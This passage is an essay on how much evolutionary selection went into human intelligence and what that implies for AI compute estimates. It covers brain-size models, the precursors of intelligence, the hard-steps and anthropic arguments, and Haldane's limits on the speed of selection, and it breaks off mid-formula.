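González-Forero began with simulated females about the size of australopiths, then changed their conditions. They now faced nature's challenges alone 60% of the time, cooperated 30% of the time and competed in pairs the other 10%, and learning had weakly diminishing returns. Adult brain mass evolved from about 0.6 to 1.3 kilograms, and body mass from about 30 to 50 kilograms. Brains had already grown somewhat without any evolution, because the same genes produced larger brains as soon as conditions changed.

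Cooperation led to smaller brains, because a female could rely on her partner's skills. Competition could start an arms race in brain size, but the brain's energy needs prevented human-sized brains and bodies from lasting.

### How well does the model fit?

With different mixes of challenges and different returns to learning, the model reproduces the adult brain and body sizes of six species of *Homo* and, less accurately, *A. afarensis*. It also produces a long childhood and an adolescence at roughly the right ages.

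The match to adult sizes is less impressive than it sounds. *Why did the human brain size evolve?* (González-Forero and Gómez-Robles, 2025) lists 26 parameters, three of which set the mix of challenges. The modellers chose those three values by searching for the best match to each species' adult brain and body size, so they had three adjustable numbers, plus a choice of learning curve, to match two measurements per species. They also adjusted five other parameters by hand to fit growth data. The match still has some value, because 12 parameters, including the brain's energy use, come from measurements, and some mixes of challenges never produce human proportions.

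The fossil record is a harder test, since the modellers did not fit the model to the path by which each species reached its final size. The path for *Homo sapiens* looks reasonable and ends with a small decrease in brain size, though about 170,000 years too early. But in the run for *Homo habilis*, brain mass swings between 400 grams and almost 1,000 before settling. Brains reach the size of those of *Homo heidelbergensis* within about 1.1 million years of the origin of *Homo*, roughly a million years earlier than in the fossil record. These dates also depend on an assumed conversion from the model's time steps to years, so the model is not an independent check on the rates of hominin brain growth.

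McElreath (2018), in *Sizing up human brain evolution*, reviewed an earlier version of the model by González-Forero and Andy Gardner. He welcomed the approach because it makes precise predictions that evidence can contradict, but noted that some of the predicted sizes depend on details such as how skill affects reproduction. The model also doesn't include cultural change, so its support for a role of culture is speculative. The 2024 version still represents culture only through the shape of the learning curve.

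A more serious limitation of the by-product claim is that the model behind it assumes skill never affects survival. Field studies have linked cognition to survival more often than to reproduction, and in the guppy experiment with a live predator, large-brained females survived better. If skill helped females escape predators in the model, it would include direct selection on skill. González-Forero and Gómez-Robles acknowledge that later versions could add an effect of skill on survival.

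### A by-product of what?

González-Forero and Gómez-Robles call the human brain in their model a "spandrel", a term that Stephen Jay Gould and Richard Lewontin borrowed from architecture for a by-product of selection for something else. They mean that selection acts directly on follicles, and that brains grow because development connects the two. The brain in the model is still useful, since it supplies the skills that feed its owner.

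Whether this counts as selection for intelligence depends on whether we mean direct or total selection. Direct selection, measured by the selection gradient, holds the other traits in the analysis fixed. Total selection also includes effects that pass through those traits. Suppose a 1% larger brain in childhood leads to 1% more skill, which brings in enough extra energy for 0.5% more follicles in adulthood. Growing and running the extra brain tissue uses energy that would have supported 0.3% more follicles. The direct gradient on brain size is zero, because a larger brain has no effect on fitness if we hold follicles fixed. The total gradient is 0.5 − 0.3, or 0.2.

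A biologist who measured brains and counted offspring but not follicles would find the gradient of 0.2 and reasonably conclude that selection favoured larger brains. This would also explain much of the disagreement with Grabowski, who included only brain and body mass.

The total gradients in González-Forero's model fit this interpretation. At the start of the run, total selection favoured larger brains at every age. Total selection on brain size weakened as brains grew and eventually turned slightly negative, but total selection for skill remained positive. He objects that total selection mixes the effects of selection and development. That is a good reason to separate the two when studying why brains evolved, but skill still contributes to fitness.

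If we call every trait that affects fitness through fertility a by-product, the term covers almost everything. A cheetah's speed helps it catch gazelles, and the meat helps it raise cubs. Speed would have no direct effect on fitness if the number of cubs were held fixed, but few biologists would deny that selection favoured fast cheetahs.

The brains in the earlier example, which grew only because bodies did, are by-products in a stronger sense, because they would have grown just as much if they had been useless. In González-Forero's model, by contrast, human-sized brains evolve when skills continue to bring in energy, and don't when a partner's skills are a good enough substitute. Selection there depends indirectly on how well the females solve problems. An engineer trying to evolve intelligence could use this kind of selection, but selection for heavier bodies would be of little use.

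Some genetic evidence links brains to fertility. González-Forero and Gómez-Robles cite findings that genes associated with skull shape are especially active in the female reproductive system, and that many of the same genes are active in the brain and the testis. But a gene can be active in two organs without the same variants improving both. For the model to hold, some variants must both enlarge the brain and increase fertility later in life.

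The result also depends on the starting point. When González-Forero simulated the human conditions starting with ancestors whose genes produced small bodies, their descendants' brains shrank to almost nothing. Earlier selection for larger bodies could therefore have been necessary for human intelligence, even if it had nothing to do with thinking at the time.

### The case for counting precursors

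The same may be true of much older traits. In 1988 Hans Moravec wrote that it was comparatively easy to make computers perform at an adult level on intelligence tests or at checkers, but difficult or impossible to give them a one-year-old's skills of perception and movement. He thought perception and movement seem easy to us because our ancestors were selected for them for so long.

*Ripples and Puddles* (Moravec, 2000) argues that reasoning depends on older abilities. People invented bookkeeping and other formal procedures within the past 10,000 years. We carry them out using social instincts that evolved over several million years, and those instincts rely on perceptual and motor mechanisms that evolved over hundreds of millions. For example, we recognise written symbols the way our ancestors recognised berries and mushrooms.

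If Moravec is right, a count that starts with the first hominins covers only about 1% of the 600 million years in which nervous systems have existed and misses most of the relevant selection.

*Robots, Re-Evolving Mind* (Moravec, 2000) illustrates how much processing the older abilities involve. The human retina detects edges and motion about ten million times a second. A computer needs a few hundred instructions for each detection, so matching the retina takes over a billion instructions a second. By contrast, people doing arithmetic use tens of billions of neurons to process only about one digit a second.

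The computer scientist Eric Baum puts the important steps even earlier, arguing in *What is Thought?* (2004) that the way genomes are organised had made evolution's search more efficient before animals had brains. According to Shulman and Bostrom, Baum estimated that 10^30 to 10^40 creatures have ever lived. That is far too few to find intelligence by trying genomes at random, since even a stretch of 70 DNA letters has more than 10^40 possible sequences.

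A well-organised genome makes it more likely that a random change will be useful. Changing a random character in a computer program usually breaks it, but changing a setting that controls the size of one part often gives another working program. Some genes act like these settings. Moravec notes that when large animals die out, their smaller relatives can quickly evolve large bodies through simple mutations in genes that regulate other genes.

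Baum also thought that genomes guide what animals learn. According to the Lifeboat Foundation's *Advisory Board* page, he saw the mind as a set of modules encoded largely in the genome, which also supplies an "inductive bias", a built-in tendency to learn some things more readily than others. *Book Review* (2004), which assesses his book, describes his argument that language involved no dramatically new ways of thinking, apart from the effect of better communication on learning. The reviewer found the argument strong but not conclusive. If it is correct, most of what human intelligence requires was already present in other apes.

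The neuroscientist Anthony Zador argues that children can't be learning mainly from labelled examples, as many artificial neural networks do, because someone who labelled an object for a child every second for a year would provide only about 30 million examples. He thinks animals rely heavily on innate structure, which has to pass through a "genomic bottleneck" because a genome is much too small to specify every connection in a large brain. Selection therefore passes on a compact set of rules for building a brain that learns well.

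Computer experiments suggest that selection can improve a network's ability to learn without improving its performance before training. Midler and Vazquez (2026), in *Evolution imposes an inductive bias that alters and accelerates learning dynamics*, combined simulated natural selection with ordinary training of neural networks. Selection alone left the networks performing about as well as unoptimised ones, but they then reached the best performance after very little training. The journal eLife called the study useful but its evidence incomplete, so it shows at most that selection can have this effect.

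### What engineers can skip

Shulman and Bostrom reply that engineers don't need to copy every step of evolution. They accept that selection for precursors of intelligence counts, but only if engineers can't easily bypass those precursors. An artificial environment could select for abstract reasoning and general problem-solving instead of fast instinctive reactions or a highly refined visual system.

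Moravec's own work partly supports this reply. He compares formal reasoning to small ripples on a deep, turbulent pool, and says ripples are easier to make in a shallow pan. Computers can do arithmetic with very few components because they do not have to run it on machinery that evolved for other purposes. Human reasoning may depend on perception because evolution could only modify existing brains, and machines do not have that history.

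Engineers can also skip the search itself if they can write a good learning algorithm directly. *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* distinguishes the algorithm a brain runs from natural selection, which gradually edits that algorithm through the genome. The same applies to Baum's argument, because programmers can choose how to represent a design instead of waiting for a useful genome to evolve.

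These replies are strongest for parts that engineers already know how to build, such as cameras, memory chips and power supplies, because nobody needs to evolve them. The replies are weaker for learning and reasoning, since a good learning algorithm is a large part of what an evolutionary search would be meant to find.

### How old is learning?

Moravec and Baum are right that some of the important selection happened early if the basic machinery of learning evolved once, long ago, as comparisons of living animals suggest. A nematode with 302 neurons can learn to associate a smell with food. Sea slugs, fruit flies and mice all form long-term memories using CREB, a protein that helps switch genes on. Lampreys are jawless fish whose ancestors separated from ours about 500 million years ago, but their basal ganglia, which help select actions, are arranged much like ours.

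But larger learning circuits have also evolved separately. The large brain regions that octopuses use for learning, for example, evolved independently of ours. The shared inheritance is mainly nerve cells, ways of changing the connections between them, and perhaps a simple plan for arranging them.

That plan could still have been the hardest part. In a set of slides on anthropic reasoning, Shulman considers why octopuses, crows and elephants all became intelligent. Intelligence may evolve fairly easily once animals have nervous systems, or their common ancestor may have happened to have a brain plan that was unusually easy to extend. In the second case, an engineer who started from a different plan might get much worse results, so the count would have to include the selection that produced the ancestor.

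Learning is so old that selection in many lineages has probably only maintained it since, which is also a reason to count less of the later selection. Most animals were not our ancestors, and selection for better vision in springtails, for example, contributed nothing to the brains of apes. So even if Moravec is right about human reasoning, his argument supports counting selection for perception and movement in our own lineage, not in every animal with a nervous system. Other animals mattered to our ancestors as food, rivals and predators, but an engineer can provide challenges without evolving each of these species.

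### What AI adds

Moravec expected robots to gain abilities in roughly the same order as animals did. In 2000 he forecast that human-sized robots with "lizardlike" minds might exist by about 2010, and that people could program them for almost any simple chore. Robots that could learn like mice would come next, followed by robots that could model the world like monkeys. *The Universal Robot*, another of his essays, puts human-like reasoning at the end of the sequence.

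AI developed in a different order. The chore robots did not arrive by 2010. By 2026, AI systems could do advanced mathematics and write complex software, but general-purpose household robots were still uncommon. The strongest language models learned largely from text, without having to control a body first. Machines can therefore reason well without the physical skills of a lizard or a mouse.

The slower progress in robotics fits Moravec's claim that perception and movement are difficult, but it does not support his further claim that reasoning depends on them. Selection may have spent hundreds of millions of years on a difficult problem that a machine does not need to solve to prove a theorem.

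However, language models learned from text written by people, whose brains had already evolved to see, move and understand one another. A model can learn from this text that dropped cups fall, without ever having seen a cup. It may therefore have acquired some of the results of earlier selection. An engineer who reran evolution without human data would not have this advantage.

The way developers train these models also gives some support to the precursor argument. They usually train a model to predict text before training it to solve mathematical or programming problems. Predicting text is not the final goal, but it builds abilities that the second stage can use. The computation needed for the model's reasoning therefore has to include both stages, and by the same logic, an account of how human intelligence evolved should include selection for useful precursors. But the precursors that a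 machine needs may be very different from those that our ancestors had.

### Which selection belongs in the count?

The answer depends on what the count is meant to measure.

| View | Selection to include | Selection to leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Only direct selection counts | Cases where cognition affects fitness with all other traits held fixed | Brain growth in González-Forero's model |
| Total selection counts | All cases where better cognition leads to more offspring, by any route | Brain growth caused only by selection for larger bodies |
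| Precursors count too | Selection that improved perception, movement or learning in our ancestors | Similar selection in unrelated lineages, and selection that only maintained these abilities |
| Genome organisation counts too | Earlier selection that made useful mutations more likely | Early selection that had no such effect |
| Only what engineers can't bypass counts | Selection for abilities that they cannot design, copy or train from data | Most selection for bodies, and much of that for perception and movement |

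Counting only direct selection is too narrow. Whether selection counts as direct depends on which other traits a researcher holds fixed, so the females in González-Forero's model could be under direct selection for skill in one analysis and not in another, even though they live and reproduce in the same way. Total selection is a better standard because it includes every way that solving problems leads to more offspring.

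An engineer who wants to rerun evolution with no human data should also count selection that built necessary precursors in our own lineage. Given the evidence that learning is ancient, it is hard to justify starting the count with the first hominins. Baum's argument could justify starting before nervous systems evolved, but only if the engineer has to evolve a good way of encoding designs instead of choosing one.

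Much less of this selection is relevant to someone who can write learning algorithms and train them on human text. Current AI systems show that engineers can bypass a large part of the selection for perception and movement. But human researchers discovered those learning algorithms, and their intelligence is a product of the evolution being measured, so we can't tell from these systems how much computation the discovery would take without them.

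## Is high intelligence rare because selection seldom favoured it, or because it is hard to find?

Around half a dozen groups of animals evolved large brains and flexible behaviour, but only one went on to build cities and radio telescopes. Perhaps many lineages could easily have evolved higher intelligence, but it rarely led to more offspring. It is also possible that greater intelligence would have led to more offspring in many lineages for millions of years, but the combinations of mutations that produce human-level intelligence were so unlikely that almost no lineage acquired them.

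These two explanations change compute estimates in opposite directions. Suppose only a thousandth of the 10^41 FLOP in Cotra's estimate came from animals under selection for cognition, and that this was enough to produce human intelligence reliably. An engineer who selected only for cognition might then need 10^38 FLOP. If instead selection favoured cognition throughout, but evolution produces human intelligence on only one in a million planets like Earth, rerunning it until it succeeded would take about 10^47 FLOP. If selection was that rare and success that unlikely, the figure would be 10^44 FLOP, so a forecaster who corrects only for how seldom selection favoured cognition could underestimate the compute needed.

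### Did selection on chimpanzees favour what makes humans powerful?

Humans and chimpanzees had a common ancestor about six million years ago, and since then only humans have learned to do science. Some people infer that intelligence can increase suddenly once a brain passes a threshold, and that AI may do the same. According to Issawiki's *Changing selection pressures argument*, the AI researcher Paul Christiano proposed a different explanation in 2018, and Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, named it in 2020.

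Ngo's *Continuing the takeoffs debate* quotes Christiano's argument that a chimpanzee's survival depends very little on designing technology, doing science or building on what others have learned. These skills must matter slightly, or humans would never have evolved, but selection on chimpanzees has mostly favoured other things. Simple changes might therefore make chimpanzees much better at all three. When a species or its surroundings change, a skill that hardly mattered can quickly become important, and progress in it will then look sudden.

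Christiano adds two reasons why selection might neglect a skill that later proves enormously useful. First, selection cannot favour a trait just because distant descendants will need it. Second, it acts mainly on individuals, and an individual gains far less from human intelligence than a whole group does. For example, someone who passes knowledge to the next generation barely benefits from doing so.

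Ngo thinks chimpanzees have fairly good general skills, such as memory, and fairly good social skills, but lack cultural skills, such as language, imitation and teaching. Other animals lack them too, including parrots, which can form words but don't have even a simple language of their own. He considers three explanations for this and gives a rough probability that each is the most important.

| Why other species lack advanced culture | Ngo's probability | What it would mean for an engineer |
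|---|---|---|
| It brings little benefit until general and social skills are good | 40% | Those other skills may have to come first |
| Selection does not directly favour it | 45% | Rewarding it directly could bring quick gains |
| It is too complex to evolve until general and social skills are good | 15% | Rewarding it early would achieve little |

The argument that early gains in intelligence brought little benefit depends on how knowledge accumulates. If each learner copies a skill correctly 90% of the time, the first mistake comes, on average, with the tenth learner. At 95% it comes with the twentieth, and at 99% with the hundredth. A modest improvement in memory or attention could therefore make culture suddenly worthwhile. But a species that copies badly could still pass on easy skills, so the benefit may rise more smoothly than in this example.

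Selection might also fail to favour culture because communication needs a listener who trusts the speaker and a speaker who gets some return for sharing useful information. Ngo is not fully persuaded, because other kinds of helping have overcome the same obstacles by starting among relatives. He still gives the explanation the highest probability, because he can imagine a few thousand years of strong artificial selection giving chimpanzees useful cultural skills.

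In later discussion he proposed a more generous test, about 100,000 years of moderately strong selection, or 4,000 chimpanzee generations if each lasts 25 years. With a gradient of 0.1 and the evolvability used in the earlier examples, a naive extrapolation has a trait growing about fortyfold. That would be enough time, so the experiment would fail only if the population ran out of useful mutations, in which case the search is hard.

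Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, objected to Ngo's description of missing culture as a possible evolutionary oversight. He compared it to a physicist who needs abstract algebra for a project on relativity and learns it quickly because of years of practice with mathematics. Anyone who measured only the physicist's skill at algebra would see a sudden leap, but the physicist had not overlooked algebra by learning physics first. Shah argued that natural selection had likewise favoured reproductive fitness all along, and that simple culture may not have improved a monkey's fitness even if it was a necessary step towards civilisation.

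This makes Ngo's first two explanations look more alike. In both, natural selection did not favour culture, either because it brought too little benefit or because the benefit went to the wrong individuals, but an engineer could reward it anyway. Ngo and Shah disagreed about what would happen if someone bred monkeys for progress towards a technological civilisation. Shah expected much smoother progress than in human evolution, while Ngo leaned slightly towards expecting it to be about as abrupt.

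Nobody has tried anything like this with primates. The nearest evidence comes from the fruit flies, which quickly evolved better learning on one task but not on another. Christiano's argument explains why chimpanzees are weak evidence about how hard human intelligence is to evolve, but for the same reason they are no evidence that it is easy. Evidence that it is easy would have to come from a lineage in which selection did favour these skills, and the only known one is our own.

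### Did better brains make still better brains worthwhile?

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, the AI theorist Yudkowsky (2013) argues that in our lineage each improvement in thinking made further improvement more valuable. He starts from how the body divides its energy. If a little more energy helped an animal more in its immune system than in its brain, selection would shift energy to the immune system until a little more helped equally in either.

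Suppose a mutation lets the human brain do the same work with 19% of the body's energy instead of 20%. If extra thinking brought little benefit, selection would favour a smaller brain, freeing energy for the rest of the body. Hominin brains grew instead. Yudkowsky concludes that better wiring must have increased the value of adding brain tissue, much as cheaper lighting can lead people to spend more on lighting.

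That conclusion needs one more assumption, because brains can also grow when energy becomes easier to obtain. A richer diet, as in the expensive-tissue hypothesis, could have made larger brains possible without any change in how well they worked.

Yudkowsky also thinks that selection on brains intensified, since competition between humans depends more on brains than competition between scorpions does. He considers the case where it became a thousand times stronger. Fossil evidence suggests a smaller increase, at least for brain size, where the net selection gradient in hominins was about 35 times the primate average. Selection on wiring could have been much stronger.

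If selection was stronger, the six million years since the split are weaker evidence that human intelligence was easy to find. Yudkowsky points out that a short period can contain a lot of selection, in which case human intelligence was harder to find than the dates suggest.

Some mutations are useful only after others have spread, which limits how much evolution could have done since our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees. By a standard formula, a mutation with a 3% advantage takes about 875 generations to spread through a population of 500,000. The split was a few hundred thousand generations ago, so a few hundred such mutations could have spread one after another. With an advantage of 0.3%, only a few dozen could have. Many others could spread at the same time, but there was no time for long chains in which each mutation depended on the one before. Yudkowsky thinks this is why human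 brains still look like enlarged chimpanzee brains.

He takes our lead over other animals as further evidence that improving intelligence did not become steadily harder. If it had, he argues, other species should have been close behind us, just as many species have venoms of similar strength. But several large-brained hominin species lived at the same time until fairly recently. Their extinction, to which humans may have contributed, could explain why no species is close behind us now.

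### Size is easy to change, but what about wiring?

The evidence on brain size supports the view that high intelligence is rare because selection seldom favoured it. Populations have plenty of heritable variation in brain size, guppies evolved larger brains within a few generations when breeders selected for them, and larger brains evolved independently in many lineages. None of this would be likely if larger brains were hard to find.

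But a bigger brain is only part of what makes humans intelligent. With the earlier evolvability and a gradient of 0.1, brains would triple in size in about 1,200 generations, or roughly 30,000 years, but hominins took more than two million years. On the weak-demand view, growth was slow because circumstances rarely rewarded a larger brain. On the hard-search view, it was slow because it depended on rare improvements in wiring that made more tissue worth the energy it used. A slowly rising optimal brain size fits both views, because either a new food source or a lucky mutation could have raised it. Fossils can't show which view is right, because skulls preserve brain size but very little of the wiring.

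Cumulative culture, in which each generation adds to what earlier ones learned, is better evidence that high intelligence is hard to find, since it seems to have transformed only one lineage. But rarity alone does not show that a trait is hard to evolve, because even an easily evolved trait would be rare if selection almost never favoured it. In *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life*, Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2024) also question whether our abilities are as distinctive as they look. Tool use, problem solving and social learning all occur in other animals to some degree, and human-like intelligence may have evolved more than once among hominins before one species displaced the others.

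### Any species that asks will find that it evolved

Our own evolution might also reveal nothing about whether the search for intelligence was easy. Shulman and Bostrom compare a universe in which most planets with life produce human-level intelligence to one in which only one planet in 10^1000 does. In either universe, every civilisation that investigates its origins will find that intelligence evolved on its planet.

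Philosophers disagree about this because they accept different principles. Under the self-sampling assumption, we should reason as if we were a random sample from all the observers in some group, such as all intelligent beings. Under the self-indication assumption, we should also treat our existence as evidence for theories on which more observers exist.

Shulman and Bostrom illustrate the difference with a coin toss. If the coin lands heads, God creates ten people in numbered rooms, and if it lands tails, a thousand. You then learn that you are in one of the first ten rooms. Under self-sampling, heads and tails are equally likely before you learn this. If the coin landed heads, everyone is in those rooms, but if it landed tails, only 1% of people are, so the probability of heads rises to 100/101. If you also assume self-indication, tails is a hundred times as likely as heads at first, because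 it leads to a hundred times as many people. Learning your room number then makes the odds even.

Self-sampling therefore gives no reason to prefer the universe where intelligence is easy to the one where it is hard, as long as the group contains only intelligent beings. Self-indication favours easy intelligence by a factor of about 10^1000. Even evidence from biology that made hard intelligence a trillion trillion times as likely as easy intelligence would make almost no difference, which many people see as a reason to doubt self-indication.

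Brewer, Lewis and Goodman (2026), in *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning*, propose multiplying two probabilities: that an observer with exactly your memories exists, and that a random choice among all observers would pick that one. Here, their method agrees with self-sampling. If intelligence is ten times as common, an observer with your memories is ten times as likely to exist, but a random choice is a tenth as likely to pick that observer because there are ten times as many to choose from. The two factors cancel, provided the universe is large enough to contain observers whether intelligence is common or rare.

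*Implications of the Pessimistic Lower Limit on the Drake Equation* (2026) describes Whitmire's objection to the view that our existence is uninformative. Before life began, Earth was like any other lifeless planet of its kind, so Whitmire treats it as a representative example and counts the appearance of life there as evidence that life starts easily. The weakness of this argument is that we study Earth because we live here. If life had started on another planet instead, its inhabitants would have chosen that planet as their example.

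### What other intelligent animals can tell us

Under self-sampling, traits that observers did not need in order to exist still provide good evidence about how easily they evolve. Suppose echolocation evolves either on 1% of planets with observers or on all of them, and we start out thinking the two equally likely. We could have existed without bats, so finding echolocation on Earth makes the second possibility a hundred times as likely as the first.

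Shulman and Bostrom apply this to octopuses, crows and elephants. Humans could have evolved even if none of these animals had become intelligent, so observer selection doesn't explain their intelligence. Their intelligence is evidence that evolution can get from a simple nervous system to good memory, learning and tool use without extraordinary luck.

The evidence has gaps. These animals may have brains that work well up to a point but cannot develop further, just as a chess program can beat any human and still be useless for other tasks. They also inherited some of the same parts. Eyes, for example, evolved separately in many lineages, but all of them use light-sensitive proteins called opsins that a common ancestor already had. Every intelligent brain on Earth might likewise depend on some obscure inherited feature that arose by luck. Mammals and birds are also not fully independent cases,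 because both groups expanded after the same mass extinction.

No animal outside our lineage has reached human-level intelligence, so we cannot use this kind of evidence to judge how hard the last stage was to evolve. Shulman and Bostrom use evidence from timing for that.

### Hard steps

In 1983 the physicist Brandon Carter noticed that intelligent life took about half of the Sun's expected lifetime to appear on Earth. Evolution and the burning of the Sun seem to have little to do with each other, so he saw no reason for their timescales to be so similar. If intelligence usually evolved much faster, we should have appeared much earlier. But if it usually takes far longer than a star lasts, the few civilisations that exist will have been lucky, and most will have appeared fairly late in their star's life. Carter concluded that intelligence is extremely rare.

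He suggested that evolution has to pass through one or more hard steps, which his later *Five or six step scenario for evolution?* (2007) defines as steps that are unlikely to happen in the time available. The economist Robin Hanson illustrated the consequences with a lock-picking example. Someone has an hour to open five locks by trial and error, and the average times needed are 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 hours. Almost everyone fails. Among the few who succeed, the three hardest locks each take about the same time, typically 0.2 or 0.3 hours, and this would be true even if one of them normally took a million years.

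The timing of a success therefore tells us little about how hard each hard step was, but it does tell us roughly how many there were. The time left at the end should be about as long as the gap between steps, which gives

number of hard steps ≈ time taken so far ÷ habitable time remaining

Earth has been habitable for about 4.4 billion years. Earlier researchers expected plants and animals to survive for about another billion years, which implies four or five hard steps. *Substantial extension of the lifetime of the terrestrial biosphere* (2024) estimates that land plants could last for up to another 1.86 billion years, which lowers the implied number of steps to about 2.4. Intelligence could still be rare with fewer steps, because a single step can be arbitrarily unlikely.

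Among planets that finish n hard steps within their habitable period, the same model gives a 0.8^n chance of finishing in the first 80% of that period. This chance is 21% for seven steps and about two in ten billion for a hundred. Shulman and Bostrom conclude that luck cannot have sped up the evolution of intelligence continuously over billions of years.

They also infer that at most one hard step took place in the six million years since our split from chimpanzees. Yudkowsky argues that even one is implausible in so short a time. If there were five steps in 5.4 billion habitable years, a given step would take under six million years in only about 0.6% of successful histories, and under 50 million years in about 5%. That counts against a hard step that only hominins could have taken.

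If other large-brained animals could also have developed cumulative culture, the wait for it began earlier. Suppose five such groups each existed for 20 million years without developing it, a total of 100 million years. If a group needed ten million years on average, the chance that none would succeed would be about 0.005%. If the average were a billion years, the chance would be about 90%. We should expect to be the first species to succeed, because any earlier one would be asking this question in our place, but if the step were quick, the first species should have arrived sooner. Cumulative culture therefore does not follow quickly from a large brain. This could be because the right mutations are rare or because selection seldom favoured them, and the timing would be the same in either case.

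### Was Earth simply not ready?

Mills and colleagues, who study how life and Earth's environment developed together, think there may have been no hard steps. They examine five popular candidates: the origin of life, photosynthesis that releases oxygen, complex cells, animals and *Homo sapiens*. Each seems to have happened once, and they are spaced fairly evenly, about 0.8 billion years apart, as the hard-steps model predicts.

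However, an event can look unique without being improbable. Evidence of other origins may have disappeared. For example, one kind of amoeba acquired its own photosynthetic structures about 100 million years ago, separately from the ancestors of plants. It has only three known species, and if they had lived and died out a billion years ago, we would probably never have known about them. Or the first lineage to succeed may fill the niche and prevent others from following, as humans may have done.

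Mills and colleagues attribute our late arrival to the slow rise of oxygen. People need more than about half of today's oxygen level to live long-term, and the atmosphere did not reliably reach this until around 400 million years ago. Humans could therefore have survived only during the last 9% of Earth's history. Fires need even more oxygen, nearly 90% of today's level.

This weakens Carter's argument considerably. If the clock for human intelligence started 400 million years ago and a billion habitable years remain, the formula gives only 0.4 hard steps since then. A single hard step is still possible, since a step that happened at some point in that 1.4-billion-year window would fall in the first 400 million years about 29% of the time. But our late arrival no longer suggests that there was one. Mills and colleagues do not claim to have disproved the hard-steps model, and the rise in oxygen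 may itself have depended on luck. Oxygen also can't explain why intelligence took another 400 million years to appear after levels were high enough.

### Where a hard search could still matter

Most candidate hard steps came before nervous systems. They might explain why intelligent life is rare in the universe, but they would add little to estimates that begin with the first neurons. Yudkowsky also points out that what is hard for evolution may be easy for engineers. Complex cells and many-celled animals may each have taken about a billion years to evolve, yet engineers have had no comparable trouble making complicated machines out of complicated parts.

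The more serious possibility is a lucky early brain design, and Shulman and Bostrom describe a case that the timing evidence would not reveal. In their scenario, nervous systems evolve quickly on most planets with animals, but usually in a form that can't develop into human-level intelligence, and the first form to appear occupies the niches a better one would need. Most of these planets would then never produce human-level intelligence. On the few that started with a good design, it would appear on an ordinary schedule, and the planet's history would look much like ours. An engineer who reran evolution from scratch might have to restart it many times, unless they copied the basic plan of an existing brain.

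## Would selection aimed at intelligence get there faster?

A population can lose only so many offspring to selection before it shrinks. If an animal dies of an infection as a juvenile, selection can't act on how well it would have learned as an adult. Selection for cognition therefore competes with every other kind of selection, whereas an engineer could let cognition alone determine which offspring are lost. The gain in speed depends on how much of natural selection acted on other traits, and on whether a search aimed directly at intelligence would still find the steps that lead to it.

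### How much can selection do in a generation?

In 1957 the geneticist J. B. S. Haldane calculated how many deaths it takes for a better gene variant to replace a worse one. Fruit of Preterition's *Selection As Noisy Channel* gives a short derivation. Suppose that animals with the better variant have an advantage s and make up a fraction p of the population. Because the others lack the variant, the population falls short of its potential by about s(1 − p) in each generation. Meanwhile, the variant's frequency rises by about s × p × (1 − p). Dividing the shortfall by the rise, and adding up the results from the starting frequency p₀ to 1, gives

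total cost = ∫ dp/p = −ln p₀

The total number of deaths doesn't depend on the advantage s, because strong selection causes more deaths per generation but finishes sooner. For a variant that starts at a frequency of 1 in 10,000, the deaths, including offspring that were never born, add up to 9.2 times the size of the population.

*Substitution load revisited* (Matheson, Exposito-Alonso and Masel, 2025) traces how later biologists interpreted this result. In the same example, the cost is about 18 for animals with two copies of each gene, and Haldane allowed up to 30. He also assumed that selection could account for only about 10% of deaths over the long term. At a cost of 30, that allows one replacement every 300 generations, or about 250 in the 74,000 generations it took hominin brains to double in size.

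Haldane's limit is probably too strict. He compared the average animal with an ideal one that carried every better variant, and no such animal is likely to exist. Warren Ewens used the best animal likely to be alive instead, and the limit for variants with a 1% advantage became one replacement every 20 generations. Masatoshi Nei and Joseph Felsenstein each started from the number of surplus offspring. If an adult has k offspring that survive everything except selection, then

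generations between replacements = −ln p₀ ÷ ln k

A variant that starts at 1 in 10,000 takes 97 generations to spread with k = 1.1, which matches Haldane's 10%, and 13 generations with k = 2.

Matheson and colleagues tested Haldane's 10% figure with records of survival and seed production for 517 genotypes of thale cress, a small weed, under eight sets of conditions. In all eight, far more than 10% of deaths contributed to selection. Cultivated plants are a poor guide to wild animals, but Haldane had little evidence for his figure either. They conclude that no single speed limit applies to all species, because the limit depends partly on whether selection acts before or after crowding reduces the population.

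Useful variants can also interfere with each other. If two arise in different animals on the same stretch of chromosome, each tends to displace the other unless recombination brings them together. *Limits to the Rate of Adaptive Substitution in Sexual Populations* (Weissman and Barton, 2012) estimates that this interference limits replacements to one per 200 generations in each centimorgan, a stretch of chromosome in which recombination occurs about 1% of the time. Human chromosomes total roughly 3,500 centimorgans, which would allow about 17 replacements per generation. A species like ours would usually run out of surplus offspring well before reaching this limit.

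### Information from differences in fitness

Biologists can also measure selection by how far it shifts the mix of genotypes from one generation to the next. For weak selection, Fruit of Preterition gives

information gained per generation ≈ ½ × variance in log fitness

The unit is the nat, which is about 1.44 bits. If log fitness has a standard deviation of 0.3, its variance is 0.09 and selection adds 0.045 nats per generation. A breeder who keeps the better half of a population adds exactly one bit, or 0.69 nats, which is about 15 times as much.

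Haldane's 9.2 and the 0.045 come from formulas that measure different things, so dividing one by the other doesn't show that one replacement uses up all the selection available in about 200 generations. For a variant with a 1% advantage, the information gained in each generation adds up to only about 0.005 nats over the whole replacement, or half the advantage, so many such replacements can go on at once.

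Hledík, Barton and Tkačik (2022), in *Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution*, prove a more general limit, which grows with population size and variation in fitness. They also find that, for a given amount of variation in fitness, selection accumulates the most information when it acts weakly on each variant. This suits traits like brain size, which depend on many variants with small effects. Average brain size can increase considerably when many of these variants become slightly more common, even if none of them completely replaces the alternatives.

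### What competes with cognition?

Most mutations that affect fitness are harmful, and Fruit of Preterition argues that most of selection's capacity goes into removing them. Some of this selection protects cognition, since a mutation that damages nerve cells usually damages learning too, but it doesn't make brains better. Shulman and Bostrom add that the same mutations keep arising even after they have reliably killed their bearers, and that evolution doesn't use similarities between the effects of different mutations. An engineer could record which changes fail and stop testing them.

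Immunity keeps using up selection because parasites evolve too. A population may replace many immune genes over a million years and end up no healthier. Competition for mates can also affect reproduction more than cognition does. A male with an excellent memory may survive several winters and still have no young because females prefer a rival with brighter colours.

It might seem that if cognition accounts for only 1% of the variation in fitness, it must evolve at only 1% of the possible speed. In fact it evolves at 10%. The response of a trait to selection is

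response = heritability × (trait's standard deviation) × (standard deviation of relative fitness) × (correlation between trait and fitness)

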